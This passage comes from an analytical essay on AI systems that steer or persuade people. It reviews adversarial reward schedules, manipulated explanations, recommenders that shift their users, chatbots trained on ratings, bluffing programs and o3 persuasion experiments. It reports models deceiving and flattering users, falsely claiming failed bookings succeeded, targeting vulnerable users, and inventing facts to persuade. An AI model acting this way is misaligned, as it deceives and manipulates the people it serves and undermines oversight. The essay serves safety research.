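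To time the rewards well, the program has to predict the person's next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which processes events one at a time and carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, from each event to the next. On each trial, the network takes in the person's last choice and whether it earned a reward, updates its hidden state, and gives a probability for each square. The researchers trained it on data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. The network was tiny, with ten units (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*).

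They then trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score. Training it on people would have taken far too long, so they used the predictor instead. On each trial, the adversary received the predictor's hidden state and probabilities, the trial number, and the number of rewards it had assigned to each square so far. It could reward both squares, one, or neither, and it scored whenever the predictor picked the target.

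Finally, the researchers tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. In these sessions, the predictor took each person's real choices as input instead of making its own, and passed its hidden state to the adversary.

The new people chose the target on 70% of trials, though equal numbers of rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary did better against the predictor itself, reaching 76.4%. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may come from differences between the people who supplied the training data and those who faced the adversary. They also describe the method as generally weak when an adversary pushes people into situations that the training data did not cover, because the network predicts them poorly there.

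Simulations against the predictor show how the adversary timed the rewards. In one, it first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the predictor had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards on trials when the predictor was likely to choose the target and so would not see them. It also rewarded the target only some of the time, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the predictor's choices. When the predictor switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. In another simulation, the predictor tended to try the other square once, get nothing, and return to the target. The adversary assigned a reward to the other square on the trial right after each of these visits.

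The accuracy of the predictor mattered a great deal. The researchers also trained an adversary against simulated Q-learners, a standard model of learning from reward that estimates the reward from each option and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. This adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network trained on people to choose it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained for people got a network that imitated Q-learners to choose the target only 55.2% of the time.

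Dan and Loewenstein had found something similar. In their simulations, a reward schedule designed for Q-learners moved them to 64%. A rule of thumb that put the target's rewards at the start and the other square's at the end moved them to 55%. A schedule designed for a detailed but mistaken model of choice did slightly worse, moving them to 53%.

These comparisons are simulations, and Dezfouli and colleagues did not test the rule-of-thumb schedule on people, so it is uncertain how much of the 20-point shift came from the network. Still, the comparisons suggest that most of it came from predicting people accurately. This favours the capacity claim, because the adversary's influence depended on how well the network predicted choices, and nobody had designed the network to represent what people think.

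### Inducing mistakes and winning trust

The second task measures how well people can stop themselves from acting. Over 350 trials, a person presses the space bar when a common shape appears, such as an orange circle, and does nothing when a rare one appears, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appears on 10% of trials, and the adversary can choose which trials those are but not how many.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a predictor on data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then trained an adversary against that predictor. The 139 people who then faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, about 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes late in the task, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because people would have stayed alert through a short burst.

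In this task the adversary's only inputs were the trial number and how many shapes of each kind it had already shown, so it had no information about the person it was facing. It had learned only a general pattern, that people's attention slips as the task goes on, and this was enough to cause extra mistakes in people it had never encountered. The effect is small, but this is the clearest of the three cases of influence without any representation of an individual's mind.

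The third task is a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and may send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever the investor sends, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. The predictor, a network with only three units, was trained on data from 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random.

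The researchers trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The profit-seeking adversary tended to repay generously in the early rounds, then much less, and nothing in the last round. If a person invested very little at the start, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fairness adversary, which played against 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the profit-seeking adversary or the random trustee. For example, if the person invested 10 units, which became 30, the fairness adversary returned about a third, so each player ended the round with 20.

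A person who played like the profit-seeking adversary would seem to be gaining the investor's trust in order to betray it. The adversary did not plan in terms of trust. It maximised a score using a three-unit predictor and the pattern, present in the training data, that people invest more after a generous repayment.

### What the hidden state contains

These predictors count as behavioural because nobody designed variables for beliefs or goals into them. They might still have developed such variables in training, as the convergence argument suggests. In the task with the squares, a person's choice presumably depends on which square they think gives better rewards. A network that predicts the choice well might therefore contain a number that rises and falls with that belief.

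Some evidence suggests that small networks do this. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reports that networks with just one to four units predicted the choices of individual animals and people better than classical models did, across eight datasets. The networks were so small that the researchers could plot how each network's internal state changed after each action and reward. They could interpret these changes as updates to the value of each option and biases towards certain choices, among other things.

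Training can also make a network store information about hidden facts that it was not directly trained to store. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) studied networks that learned to act when they could observe only part of their surroundings. In the paper, "beliefs" are the correct probabilities for what a network can't observe, given what it has observed. Training rewarded the networks only for estimating how good each action was. As training went on, their hidden states still came to carry more information about the beliefs that mattered for acting well, and less about those that did not. These beliefs were about the environment, not another person's mind. But if a person's expectations help to predict their choices, training may well make a network store information about them in the same way.

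Other results count against interpreting the hidden state as a person's opinion. In *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019), Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the choices of 101 people, some of whom had depression or bipolar disorder, as they pressed one of two buttons to earn snacks. The networks predicted these choices better than several versions of Q-learning and a statistical regression, partly because they reproduced two patterns. Healthy people and people with depression were more likely to switch buttons just after earning a reward, the opposite of what standard Q-learning predicts. Some participants, especially those with bipolar disorder, alternated between the buttons in runs of equal length. Pressing each button three times in turn, for example, looks more like a habit than an opinion about which button is better.

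Dezfouli and colleagues also suggest that a network may detect from someone's first few choices that they learn quickly, and use this to predict their later choices. The network would then be using information about what kind of person they are, which the person presumably doesn't work out during the task. The researchers conclude that the network may predict people by mechanisms that are poor models of how people choose.

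Similar networks can predict choices that depend on what people think of each other. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, used 8,257 records of people playing repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They gave a network with two layers of five units only the players' past moves. Its predictions of individual play had a mean squared error of 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.75 for two statistical models, and it closely matched the overall rate of cooperation.

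The state of the ten-unit network could qualify as a mentalistic representation in a thin sense, if part of it followed the person's opinion of the squares. Whiten's test can't settle whether it does, because the test looks for one variable that many behaviours share, and the network predicts only one kind of behaviour. It would be more informative to change the person's opinion in another way, such as by telling them that the other square was about to give a reward. The person would probably choose that square, but the network has no input for words, so it would predict the same choice as before. In Butterfill's terms, the network at most tracks the opinion within a narrow range and does not represent it.

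A defender of the structural claim could reply that even this thin state should count as a mentalistic representation. The claim would then cover the adversary, but it would also prohibit any ten-number summary of a person's choices that predicts the next one, because such a summary will often vary with what the person thinks. That would limit prediction itself, so the structural claim would become a capacity claim.

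### Explanations written to change a decision

The tasks with squares and shapes are far from ordinary work. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) applied a similar method to people who make decisions with an AI's advice. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or judged whether a text was biased or toxic. In each task, they saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature, such as age or occupation, had contributed to it.

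Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people for each task. They then trained a two-layer neural network to predict whether a person would answer yes or no, given the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its accuracy ranged from 65% on the biased-text task to 79% on the reoffending task. The network had no memory from one decision to the next, so it could not learn about an individual over time. For the two text tasks, it also used features from BERT, a pretrained language model, which could carry information about how people think. The two tasks that used tables of facts are therefore clearer examples of steering people without representing their beliefs or goals.

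They then used the network to design explanations. A program started with random scores and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the network's predicted probability that a person would give the desired answer. The scores still had to support the AI's recommendation overall. In the hostile version, the desired answers were unfair to one group. For example, the aim was for participants to predict that black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

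New participants received the same AI recommendations, with either the altered explanations or ordinary ones from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP. Li and Yin measured unfairness by comparing how often participants made each kind of mistake about each group. The altered explanations significantly widened the gap in false positives (wrong "yes" answers) for income and reoffending. They widened the gap in false negatives for biased texts, but the effect was marginal for toxic texts. When the network was instead used to steer people toward the answer most likely to be correct, the altered explanations made participants more accurate in every task except toxicity, where they were already right more than 80% of the time.

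The altered explanations didn't report the AI's actual reasons, so the hostile version manipulates people by deceiving them. Participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect anything wrong. The ratings support this only indirectly, because a participant can doubt an explanation without rating it low for usefulness.

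With 65% accuracy, the network predicted individuals only somewhat better than guessing, which would be right about half the time if the two answers were equally common. Its predictions were still good enough to change the pattern of mistakes across a group. A capacity limit based on how accurately a system predicts each person could therefore allow a good deal of influence over many people.

### A program with four counters

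A program can also steer people without any trained predictor. Suppose a news site has two headlines for the same story. A program shows headline A to 1,000 people and headline B to another 1,000. Headline A gets 100 clicks and headline B gets 150, so the program shows only headline B from then on. It stores four counts, which are the number of times it showed each headline and the number of clicks each one got. The gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce, so the site can expect roughly 50 more clicks per 1,000 further readers than headline A would get.

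The program has changed what people do without representing any reader's curiosity, worries or opinions. Whether it predicts people is less obvious. One could say that it doesn't, because it contains no forecast. It keeps the headline with more clicks, which it can do without calculating a click rate, and it can't estimate how a third headline would do. On this view, the programmer makes the prediction that tomorrow's readers will behave like today's.

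But the counters do carry information about how people choose, which makes them a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. And 150 out of 1,000 is an estimate of how likely a reader is to click if the program shows headline B. Removing the counters shows how much they contribute. Suppose a program remembers only which headline it is showing, keeps it after a click and switches after a failure to click. It leaves headline A 90% of the time and headline B 85% of the time, so in the long run it shows headline B on this share of occasions:

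0.90 / (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

Its click rate would be about 12.6%, compared with 12.5% for choosing headlines at random and 15% for the program with counters. The counters provide only a very simple prediction, but almost all the influence in this example depends on them. A developer who counted only elaborate forecasts as prediction would overlook this one.

The program's main weakness is that it has to learn everything from people's reactions. Testing 1,000 headlines on 1,000 readers each would take a million readers, whereas a network trained on earlier headlines could reject most of the bad ones before anyone saw them. A trial-and-error system is therefore limited by how many people it can experiment on and how quickly it gets results. A news site can run such a test in a morning, but a program that submits one reactor part a month to five engineers would learn very little about them this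 way. It might learn more if someone trained it on the records of thousands of past inspections.

### Recommenders that change their audience

Recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for each user, do something similar with millions of items. They usually contain trained predictors as well as counters. They serve the same users for years, so their recommendations can change the people whose clicks they later learn from.

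In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike (2020) study auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender can get more clicks by finding better articles for its current readers, but also by changing their tastes or driving away those who are hard to please.

Training a system only to get the next click does not obviously reward it for changing its readers, because any extra clicks come later. Krueger and colleagues found that the way developers train and select systems can reward such changes anyway. Suppose a company runs two copies of a recommender on separate groups of readers. The first copy gets clicks on 12% of its recommendations every week. The second gets 11% in the first week, but its sensational articles change what its readers like, and by the fourth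 week it gets 14%. If the company then replaces the first copy with the second, it has selected the system that got more clicks by changing its readers' tastes, although neither copy represents what readers will like in the future.

The researchers built a small test of this kind. An artificial agent could take an action that reduced its immediate reward slightly but brought a larger reward at the next step. They trained it to value only the immediate reward, so it should never have taken that action. When they added an outer process that periodically replaced less successful agents with copies of more successful ones, the agents sometimes learned to take it. In a simulated recommender, strong selection of this sort also improved performance, partly by changing the simulated users. One remedy was to keep moving the learners between groups of users, so that a learner did not benefit from the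 changes it had caused. This helped in their tests, but the users were simple equations, so the results show that the mechanism can work but don't measure how strong it is among real people.

Experiments on real platforms have had mixed results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This greatly reduced the time users spent on the platforms, but did not significantly change the political attitudes the researchers measured over three months.

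Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did find an effect on attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days, they used a language model to find hostile political posts in X users' feeds and moved those posts up or down. This changed participants' warmth toward the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The program classified posts and didn't need to represent what any particular reader believed.

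### Language models trained on user feedback

A chatbot can also learn from people's reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to get positive ratings from users simulated by another language model. The models acted as therapists, booked travel and gave advice. They reliably learned harmful ways to raise their ratings. In the booking task, a model could get a good rating by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded.

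In some experiments only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate these users, while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Further safety training and filtering by another model helped in some cases, but in others made the manipulation subtler.

In April 2025, a related problem appeared outside the laboratory. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Because OpenAI made several changes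 at once, the incident does not show how much the ratings contributed, but it fits what Williams and colleagues found.

Batu El and James Zou (2025) obtained similar results in *Moloch's Bargain* when they trained language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing.

These language models provide weaker evidence for the structural claim than the small networks do. A thumbs-up doesn't refer to a user's beliefs, and training on such ratings can select manipulative behaviour whatever mechanism produces it. But unlike the program with four counters, the models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. A model that identifies the vulnerable 2% may therefore represent something about what those users want, or it may rely on a few telltale phrases. The ratings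 alone can't show which. It would take separate experiments to find out whether tracking a listener's beliefs makes a model more persuasive in conversation.

### Bluffing without knowing the opponent

All the systems above had some information about people, even if only in counters. Poker programs show that a system can learn a form of deception without human data.

A simplified game shows how this works. The pot starts at $100. A program draws a card that its opponent can't see and that is equally likely to win or lose. The program may then bet $100. If it doesn't bet, the card determines who wins the pot. If it bets, the opponent can either fold, which gives the program the pot, or match the bet, in which case the card determines who wins the full $300.

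Suppose the program always bets with a winning card and bets half the time with a losing one. One-third of its bets are then bluffs. An opponent who calls the bet gains $200 one-third of the time and loses $100 two-thirds of the time:

1/3 × $200 − 2/3 × $100 = $0

Folding also earns the opponent nothing, so the opponent can't gain by switching between the two. The program earns $75 a round on average whatever the opponent does, compared with $50 if nobody could bet. This is an equilibrium strategy, meaning neither player can gain by changing their own play while the other's stays the same. The program can calculate this strategy from the rules without estimating what the opponent thinks.

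*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. During a game it searched ahead to improve its strategy, but it did not adapt to particular opponents' habits. In one experiment it played 10,000 hands against professionals, five at a time, and won by a statistically significant margin. An equilibrium strategy is guaranteed not to lose on average only in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Pluribus faced five opponents at once, so the evidence for its success is experimental, not theoretical.

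DeepNash, a DeepMind program, plays Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. It learned by playing against itself, with no explicit model of its opponent. *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning* (Perolat et al., 2022) reports that DeepNash won 84% of its matches against expert players on an online platform. In one game, it chased a strong enemy piece with a weak scout, as if the scout were its most powerful piece. The human opponent attacked the scout with a spy, which can defeat that powerful piece, and lost the spy.

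Strategies that hid the ranks of DeepNash's pieces won more often against its own copies, so training strengthened them. This did not require DeepNash to want its opponent to hold a false belief, though someone watching the Stratego game would naturally describe it that way. These programs do have some information about other players, however. Pluribus keeps probabilities for the cards its opponents may hold, and the rules of both games fix what every player wants, so neither program has to learn anyone's goals.

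The programs have no information about how people differ from good players. In the simplified game, suppose an opponent folds 80% of the time. A program with this information could bet with every card and average $120 with a winning card and $60 with a losing one, or $90 overall. The equilibrium program would still earn $75. That information is worth $15 a round, and a table of the opponent's past folds would be enough to provide it.

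The equilibrium approach also works less well when players need to cooperate. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained a program without human data to play Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, in a version that allows no talking. The program played extremely well in a two-player version. In the full seven-player game, it learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of programs initially trained on human games. There are many workable ways to form an alliance, and the rules don't determine which ones people use. Similarly, no rulebook lists what an engineer inspecting a design will notice or accept. A program could learn to bluff at poker from the rules alone, but to mislead that engineer reliably it would need some source of information about how engineers react.

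## Does tracking what people believe and want make a system more persuasive?

A program that misleads an engineer might rely only on general patterns, such as which kinds of argument engineers usually accept. It might do better if it also tracked what that particular engineer believes and wants. Ordinary persuasion experiments can't show whether this tracking helps, because a language model that changes someone's mind may have tailored its argument to that person or may have used one that works on most people.

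Moore and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by controlling what the persuader knew about the listener. The persuaders were either people or OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025.

### A game with nine facts

In the game, a persuader and a target exchange text messages, and the target then chooses one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals are policies on large language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the safety of the models, the speed of their development and the public's trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects (three for each proposal) and needs the target to choose a particular proposal. The target knows only five of the effects at the start and may not value the same things as the persuader.

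Suppose a persuader wants the target to choose Proposal A. The target values safety, speed and trust equally, so it scores each proposal by adding a point for each of these the proposal raises and subtracting a point for each it lowers. At the start, the target knows that C raises trust, but it doesn't know four other facts: A raises speed, C lowers safety, B raises speed, and B raises trust. The first two facts help the persuader, and the last two hurt.

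| What the target has learned | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| The two helpful facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Either helpful fact alone leaves A tied with C, so the persuader needs both. A persuader who tells the target everything loses to B.

Moore and colleagues calculated how often a persuader would win by luck. If it discloses n facts at random, with repeats allowed, it wins when it has disclosed both helpful facts and neither harmful one:

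P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ − 2(6/9)ⁿ + (5/9)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of never disclosing a harmful fact. The second subtracts the cases where either helpful fact is missing, and the third adds back the cases where both are missing, because the second subtracts those twice. The probability peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

In the revealed version of the game, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden version, the persuader has to ask or guess. The target was a bot, a person acting on values the researchers assigned, or a person acting on their own values. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

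| Target | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Human persuaders, hidden | Human persuaders, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People playing assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

### A target that only facts can move

The bot always chose the proposal that scored highest on the facts it had. It believed whatever the persuader told it and answered truthfully when asked what it knew or valued, but it volunteered nothing. Charm and pressure had no effect. In the hidden version, a persuader could beat chance only by asking about the bot's knowledge and values, working out which two facts would change its choice, and keeping quiet about the others.

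o3 played about 200 games in each version and did no better than chance in the hidden one. It disclosed 5.3 facts per game on average, and by the formula above, someone disclosing five facts at random would win about 7% of the time, close to o3's 6%. In one hidden game, o3 opened by announcing that its proposal would speed up the development of language models and raise public trust in them. The bot disliked both. o3 first asked what the bot valued in its fourth message, after it had already given the bot reasons to reject the proposal.

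The human results came from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), in which 124 people played against the bot. In the hidden version, they asked more questions than o3 did (6.1 per game against 4.7) and disclosed fewer than half as many facts. They won 29% of these games, though some people won every game they played and others won none.

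Showing people the bot's knowledge and values did not significantly change their success rate, which was 22% with this information and 29% without it. The same information raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. Moore and colleagues suggest that the game requires two abilities: finding out what the target knows and values, and calculating which facts will change its choice. o3 was poor at finding out this information but very good at the calculation, which people found hard even when they had everything they needed.

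The revealed version requires little understanding of minds. A persuader could mention only what the target will like about the persuader's proposal and what it will dislike about its current favourite. In the example with Proposal A, this rule selects exactly the two helpful facts. The rule depends on information about a mind, namely the target's values, but a system can apply it through a learned association between stated preferences and successful messages. Moore and colleagues take o3's results as a sign of this associative style of theory of mind.

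The 6% has other possible explanations. The researchers acknowledge that o3 may have had trouble planning over several steps or keeping track of what it had learned. It may also have coped badly with a partner that gave short stock replies, since it learned from human conversations in which people usually cooperate. Errors by GPT-4o, the language model the bot used to recognise questions and disclosures, may also have contributed. When a researcher checked 74 messages by hand, GPT-4o had missed 8 of 34 disclosures. But human persuaders played with the same bot and still won 29% of their hidden games, so these errors alone are unlikely to explain o3's failure.

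### People who play a part

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the targets. Each person received a list of likes and dislikes to role-play, and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the hidden version, o3 persuaded 22 of 43 people. It asked an average of 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or valued.

Moore and colleagues then worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts. It would have accepted o3's proposal in only about one of those 43 games. Similarly, the human persuaders succeeded in 34% of their hidden games but would have persuaded the bot in 2%.

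Mistakes alone do not explain the targets' choices. Across both versions and both kinds of persuader, they made the same choice as the bot would have in 61% of games, and in another 20% they chose something that scored equally well on what they had heard. In the remaining 19%, their choice was better for them than the bot's, judged on all nine facts. Ties explain part of the difference between the targets and the bot. In the example with Proposal A, a target who learns only that A raises speed will score A and C equally. The bot then stays with C, its first choice, but a person may go along with a persuader who obviously wants A, since A seems just as good for them.

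People also volunteer information about what they value, for example by asking which proposal would do the most for the environment, and this makes the hidden version more like the revealed one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because facts chosen to fit what people volunteered would have persuaded the bot as well. Some of the persuaders' success must have come from things the bot ignored, such as ties, rhetoric and arguments about what the target ought to value.

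The experiment therefore shows that o3 could persuade people without the questioning and planning that it needed against the bot. It persuaded about half of the people it talked to, and did at least as well as the human persuaders. This is a serious problem for anyone who would support the structural claim with a behavioural test. A developer who tested o3 only against the bot might have concluded that it could not work out what others think, and so could not steer them. Failing such a test gives little assurance about influence. However, o3 may still have represented its listeners' beliefs, because it might have inferred something from what they typed without asking.

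o3 succeeded in 66% of the 35 games in which it could see people's assigned values and 51% of the 43 games in which it could not. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.257), and a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 7 percentage points to a gain of 36. The experiment was too small to tell whether seeing the values gave o3 no benefit or a large one.

### People with their own values

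In the third experiment, the targets acted on their own preferences. They first completed a survey about what they would like to see increase or decrease, and in the revealed version the persuader could see their relevant answers. Persuaders could now also succeed by changing what the targets cared about.

o3 persuaded 10 of 23 people in the hidden version and 17 of 18 in the revealed one. If we treat the games as independent, rough 95% intervals are 26% to 63% for the hidden version and 74% to 99% for the revealed one. This is the best evidence in the study that knowing a real person's beliefs and values makes o3 more persuasive, but it depends on which games the researchers counted.

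The researchers had decided in advance to exclude any game in which the target's choice before the conversation did not match the values inferred from the survey. This removed 72% of o3's completed hidden games and 78% of its revealed ones. When they put those games back, the difference between the two versions was no longer significant (p = 0.127).

There is a reasonable case for excluding them. If someone's first choice contradicts their survey answers, those answers may be a poor guide to what they want, and showing them to the persuader should help less. The persuader also can't have caused the mismatch, because the target made that choice before reading any messages. If that's right, the smaller set of games better shows how much accurate information about a person helps. But a real system would often have inaccurate information, so the full set may be closer to practice. Either way,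 18 games are too few to support a precise figure such as 94%.

The comparison with human persuaders is more robust. In the revealed version, o3 did better than people under either rule (p = 0.013 under the stricter one). In the hidden version, o3 and people did about equally well under the stricter rule, but o3 did significantly better when the researchers included all completed games.

o3 may have succeeded partly by making things up. The game materials stated only whether each proposal raised, lowered or did not affect something. In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a target that one proposal's turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20%, and that analysts expected coastal incomes to rise by about 12% in five years. None of this was in the game. The target had just said that the health of the oceans mattered most to them, so o3 was tailoring its invented details to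 a value the target had stated. The earlier study had blocked false statements about the proposals, but there are many ways around such a limit in open conversation with people.

The experiments with human targets give good support to the conclusion that a system may persuade people without finding out much about their minds. Information about their minds may still make it more persuasive. Across the three experiments, the evidence for this is very strong with the bot, suggestive with people acting on their own values, and inconclusive with people playing assigned ones.

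### Newer models and silent characters

o3's failure against the bot continued an existing pattern. Moore and colleagues' earlier study had tested o1-preview, a previous OpenAI reasoning model, which won 78% of its revealed games but did not significantly beat chance in the hidden version. That gives two generations of OpenAI models with the same weakness. It is not a safe basis for claims about systems released since April 2025, which may plan and ask questions much better.

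*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a related test for several later models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. A model receives a goal about what characters in a simulated environment should believe, and must achieve it through actions. It can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms or containers, and change an object's condition. The characters only observe what happens. The test has 120 goals, some of which combine two or three simpler ones, in each of five settings, for a total of 600 tasks.

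Suppose the goal is for Anna to think the keys are in the drawer while Ben knows they are in a box. The model can put the keys in the drawer while both watch, send Anna out, and then move the keys to the box in front of Ben. This requires planning towards a false belief, which the standard false-belief task does not. A model could still do this by recording where each character last saw each object, which Butterfill and Apperly call registration, and it wouldn't need to track what anyone wants.

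The test therefore doesn't replicate the persuasion game. Its characters can't misunderstand, object or volunteer what they care about, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether this kind of planning makes a model better at persuading people.

### How much the machine can say

Another approach is to look at what gives language models their advantage over skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In the experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral topic.

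Ordinary crowd workers raised agreement by 4.7 percentage points, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament among 1,154 crowd workers raised it by 7.2. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent an average of eight hours on paid research. The AI systems raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

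The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that showed them how the AI had been instructed and what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose slightly, to 9.7 points, but the rise was not statistically significant, and the AI was still 4.1 points ahead.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies removed its lead. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to messages of about 51 words and delays of about 92 seconds. The estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was then 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

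The unrestricted AI moved opinions by roughly 14 points, and limiting how much it could say, and how quickly, reduced that by 4.2 points, or about 30%. This did not require removing anything the models represented about people or knowing how they work inside. But the limit only brought the AI down to the level of some of the world's best debaters, so it would not make such a system safe to leave alone with an inspector.

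The result also suggests that the AI outperformed experts because it could say more, not because it better understood the person it was talking to. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary what the AI knew about that person, and longer messages leave more room to answer someone's particular concerns. A model that had identified those concerns exactly might still not be able to address them in 51 words, so some of the lost effect could have come from tailoring.

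Moore and colleagues also suspected that o3 was succeeding through volume, because it disclosed about twice as many facts per game as human persuaders did when the people it was persuading acted on their own values. Their statistics don't clearly support this. Within the second and third experiments, the number of different facts disclosed had no significant relationship with success, and in the second, longer messages were associated with less success. This may be because the game has only nine facts to disclose, whereas a debate about a real policy has no such limit. Almost all the long messages also came from o3, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of who was writing.

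Tailoring might matter more with attentive listeners. Psychologists distinguish persuasion in which people weigh an argument carefully from persuasion in which they respond to cues such as confidence or length. Moore and colleagues predict that humans may outperform models like o3 when the target is thinking carefully, because humans can design an argument around what the target believes. Hackenburg and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The lead shrank as predicted, but the AI was still well ahead. Knowing about an issue is also different from thinking carefully about it, so the prediction remains untested. The prediction matters for a domain-restricted system because its inspectors would usually be both informed and attentive.

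The AI's advantage extended beyond stated opinions to real donations. In the last of the four experiments, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children.

### What personal information adds

Personalisation is the most direct way to give a persuader information about its listener. An earlier trial by Hackenburg and a partly different team, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), compared personalisation with other ways of making a model more persuasive. It involved nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

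Giving a model personal information about its listener increased its persuasive effect by less than one percentage point on average. Training models specifically for persuasion increased their effect by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. These are relative increases, so if a model normally moves opinions by 8 points, a 51% increase adds about 4 points. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Models persuaded more when they fit more factual claims into the conversation, although the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

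Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) drew a more favourable conclusion about personalisation in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. Participants debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents only when it had these facts. But a significant result in one condition and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the facts made the difference. The larger trial directly compared models with and without personal information, so its estimate deserves more weight.

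These trials measure what a model gains from receiving personal information in advance, beyond what it picks up during the conversation. They don't compare a model that tracks its listener's beliefs with one that can't, so a small benefit from personalisation doesn't mean that tracking beliefs is useless. Someone's age and party are weak clues to why they oppose a particular policy, and a model without a profile can still learn a great deal during the conversation, because people explain what they object to.

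Whether this tracking helps also depends on the task. Thousands of people may oppose a tax for the same few reasons, so one good set of arguments will work on many of them. In Moore and colleagues' game with the bot, the values and the missing facts changed every time, so no standard argument could work reliably. Persuading one engineer to overlook one flaw in one design could resemble either case. If most engineers tend to trust a certain kind of test result, the system can rely on that tendency, much as the adversary built by Dezfouli and colleagues exploited a general lapse of attention. If the engineer has an unusual worry about this design, the system would need to find out what it is.

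### Agents with instructions to manipulate

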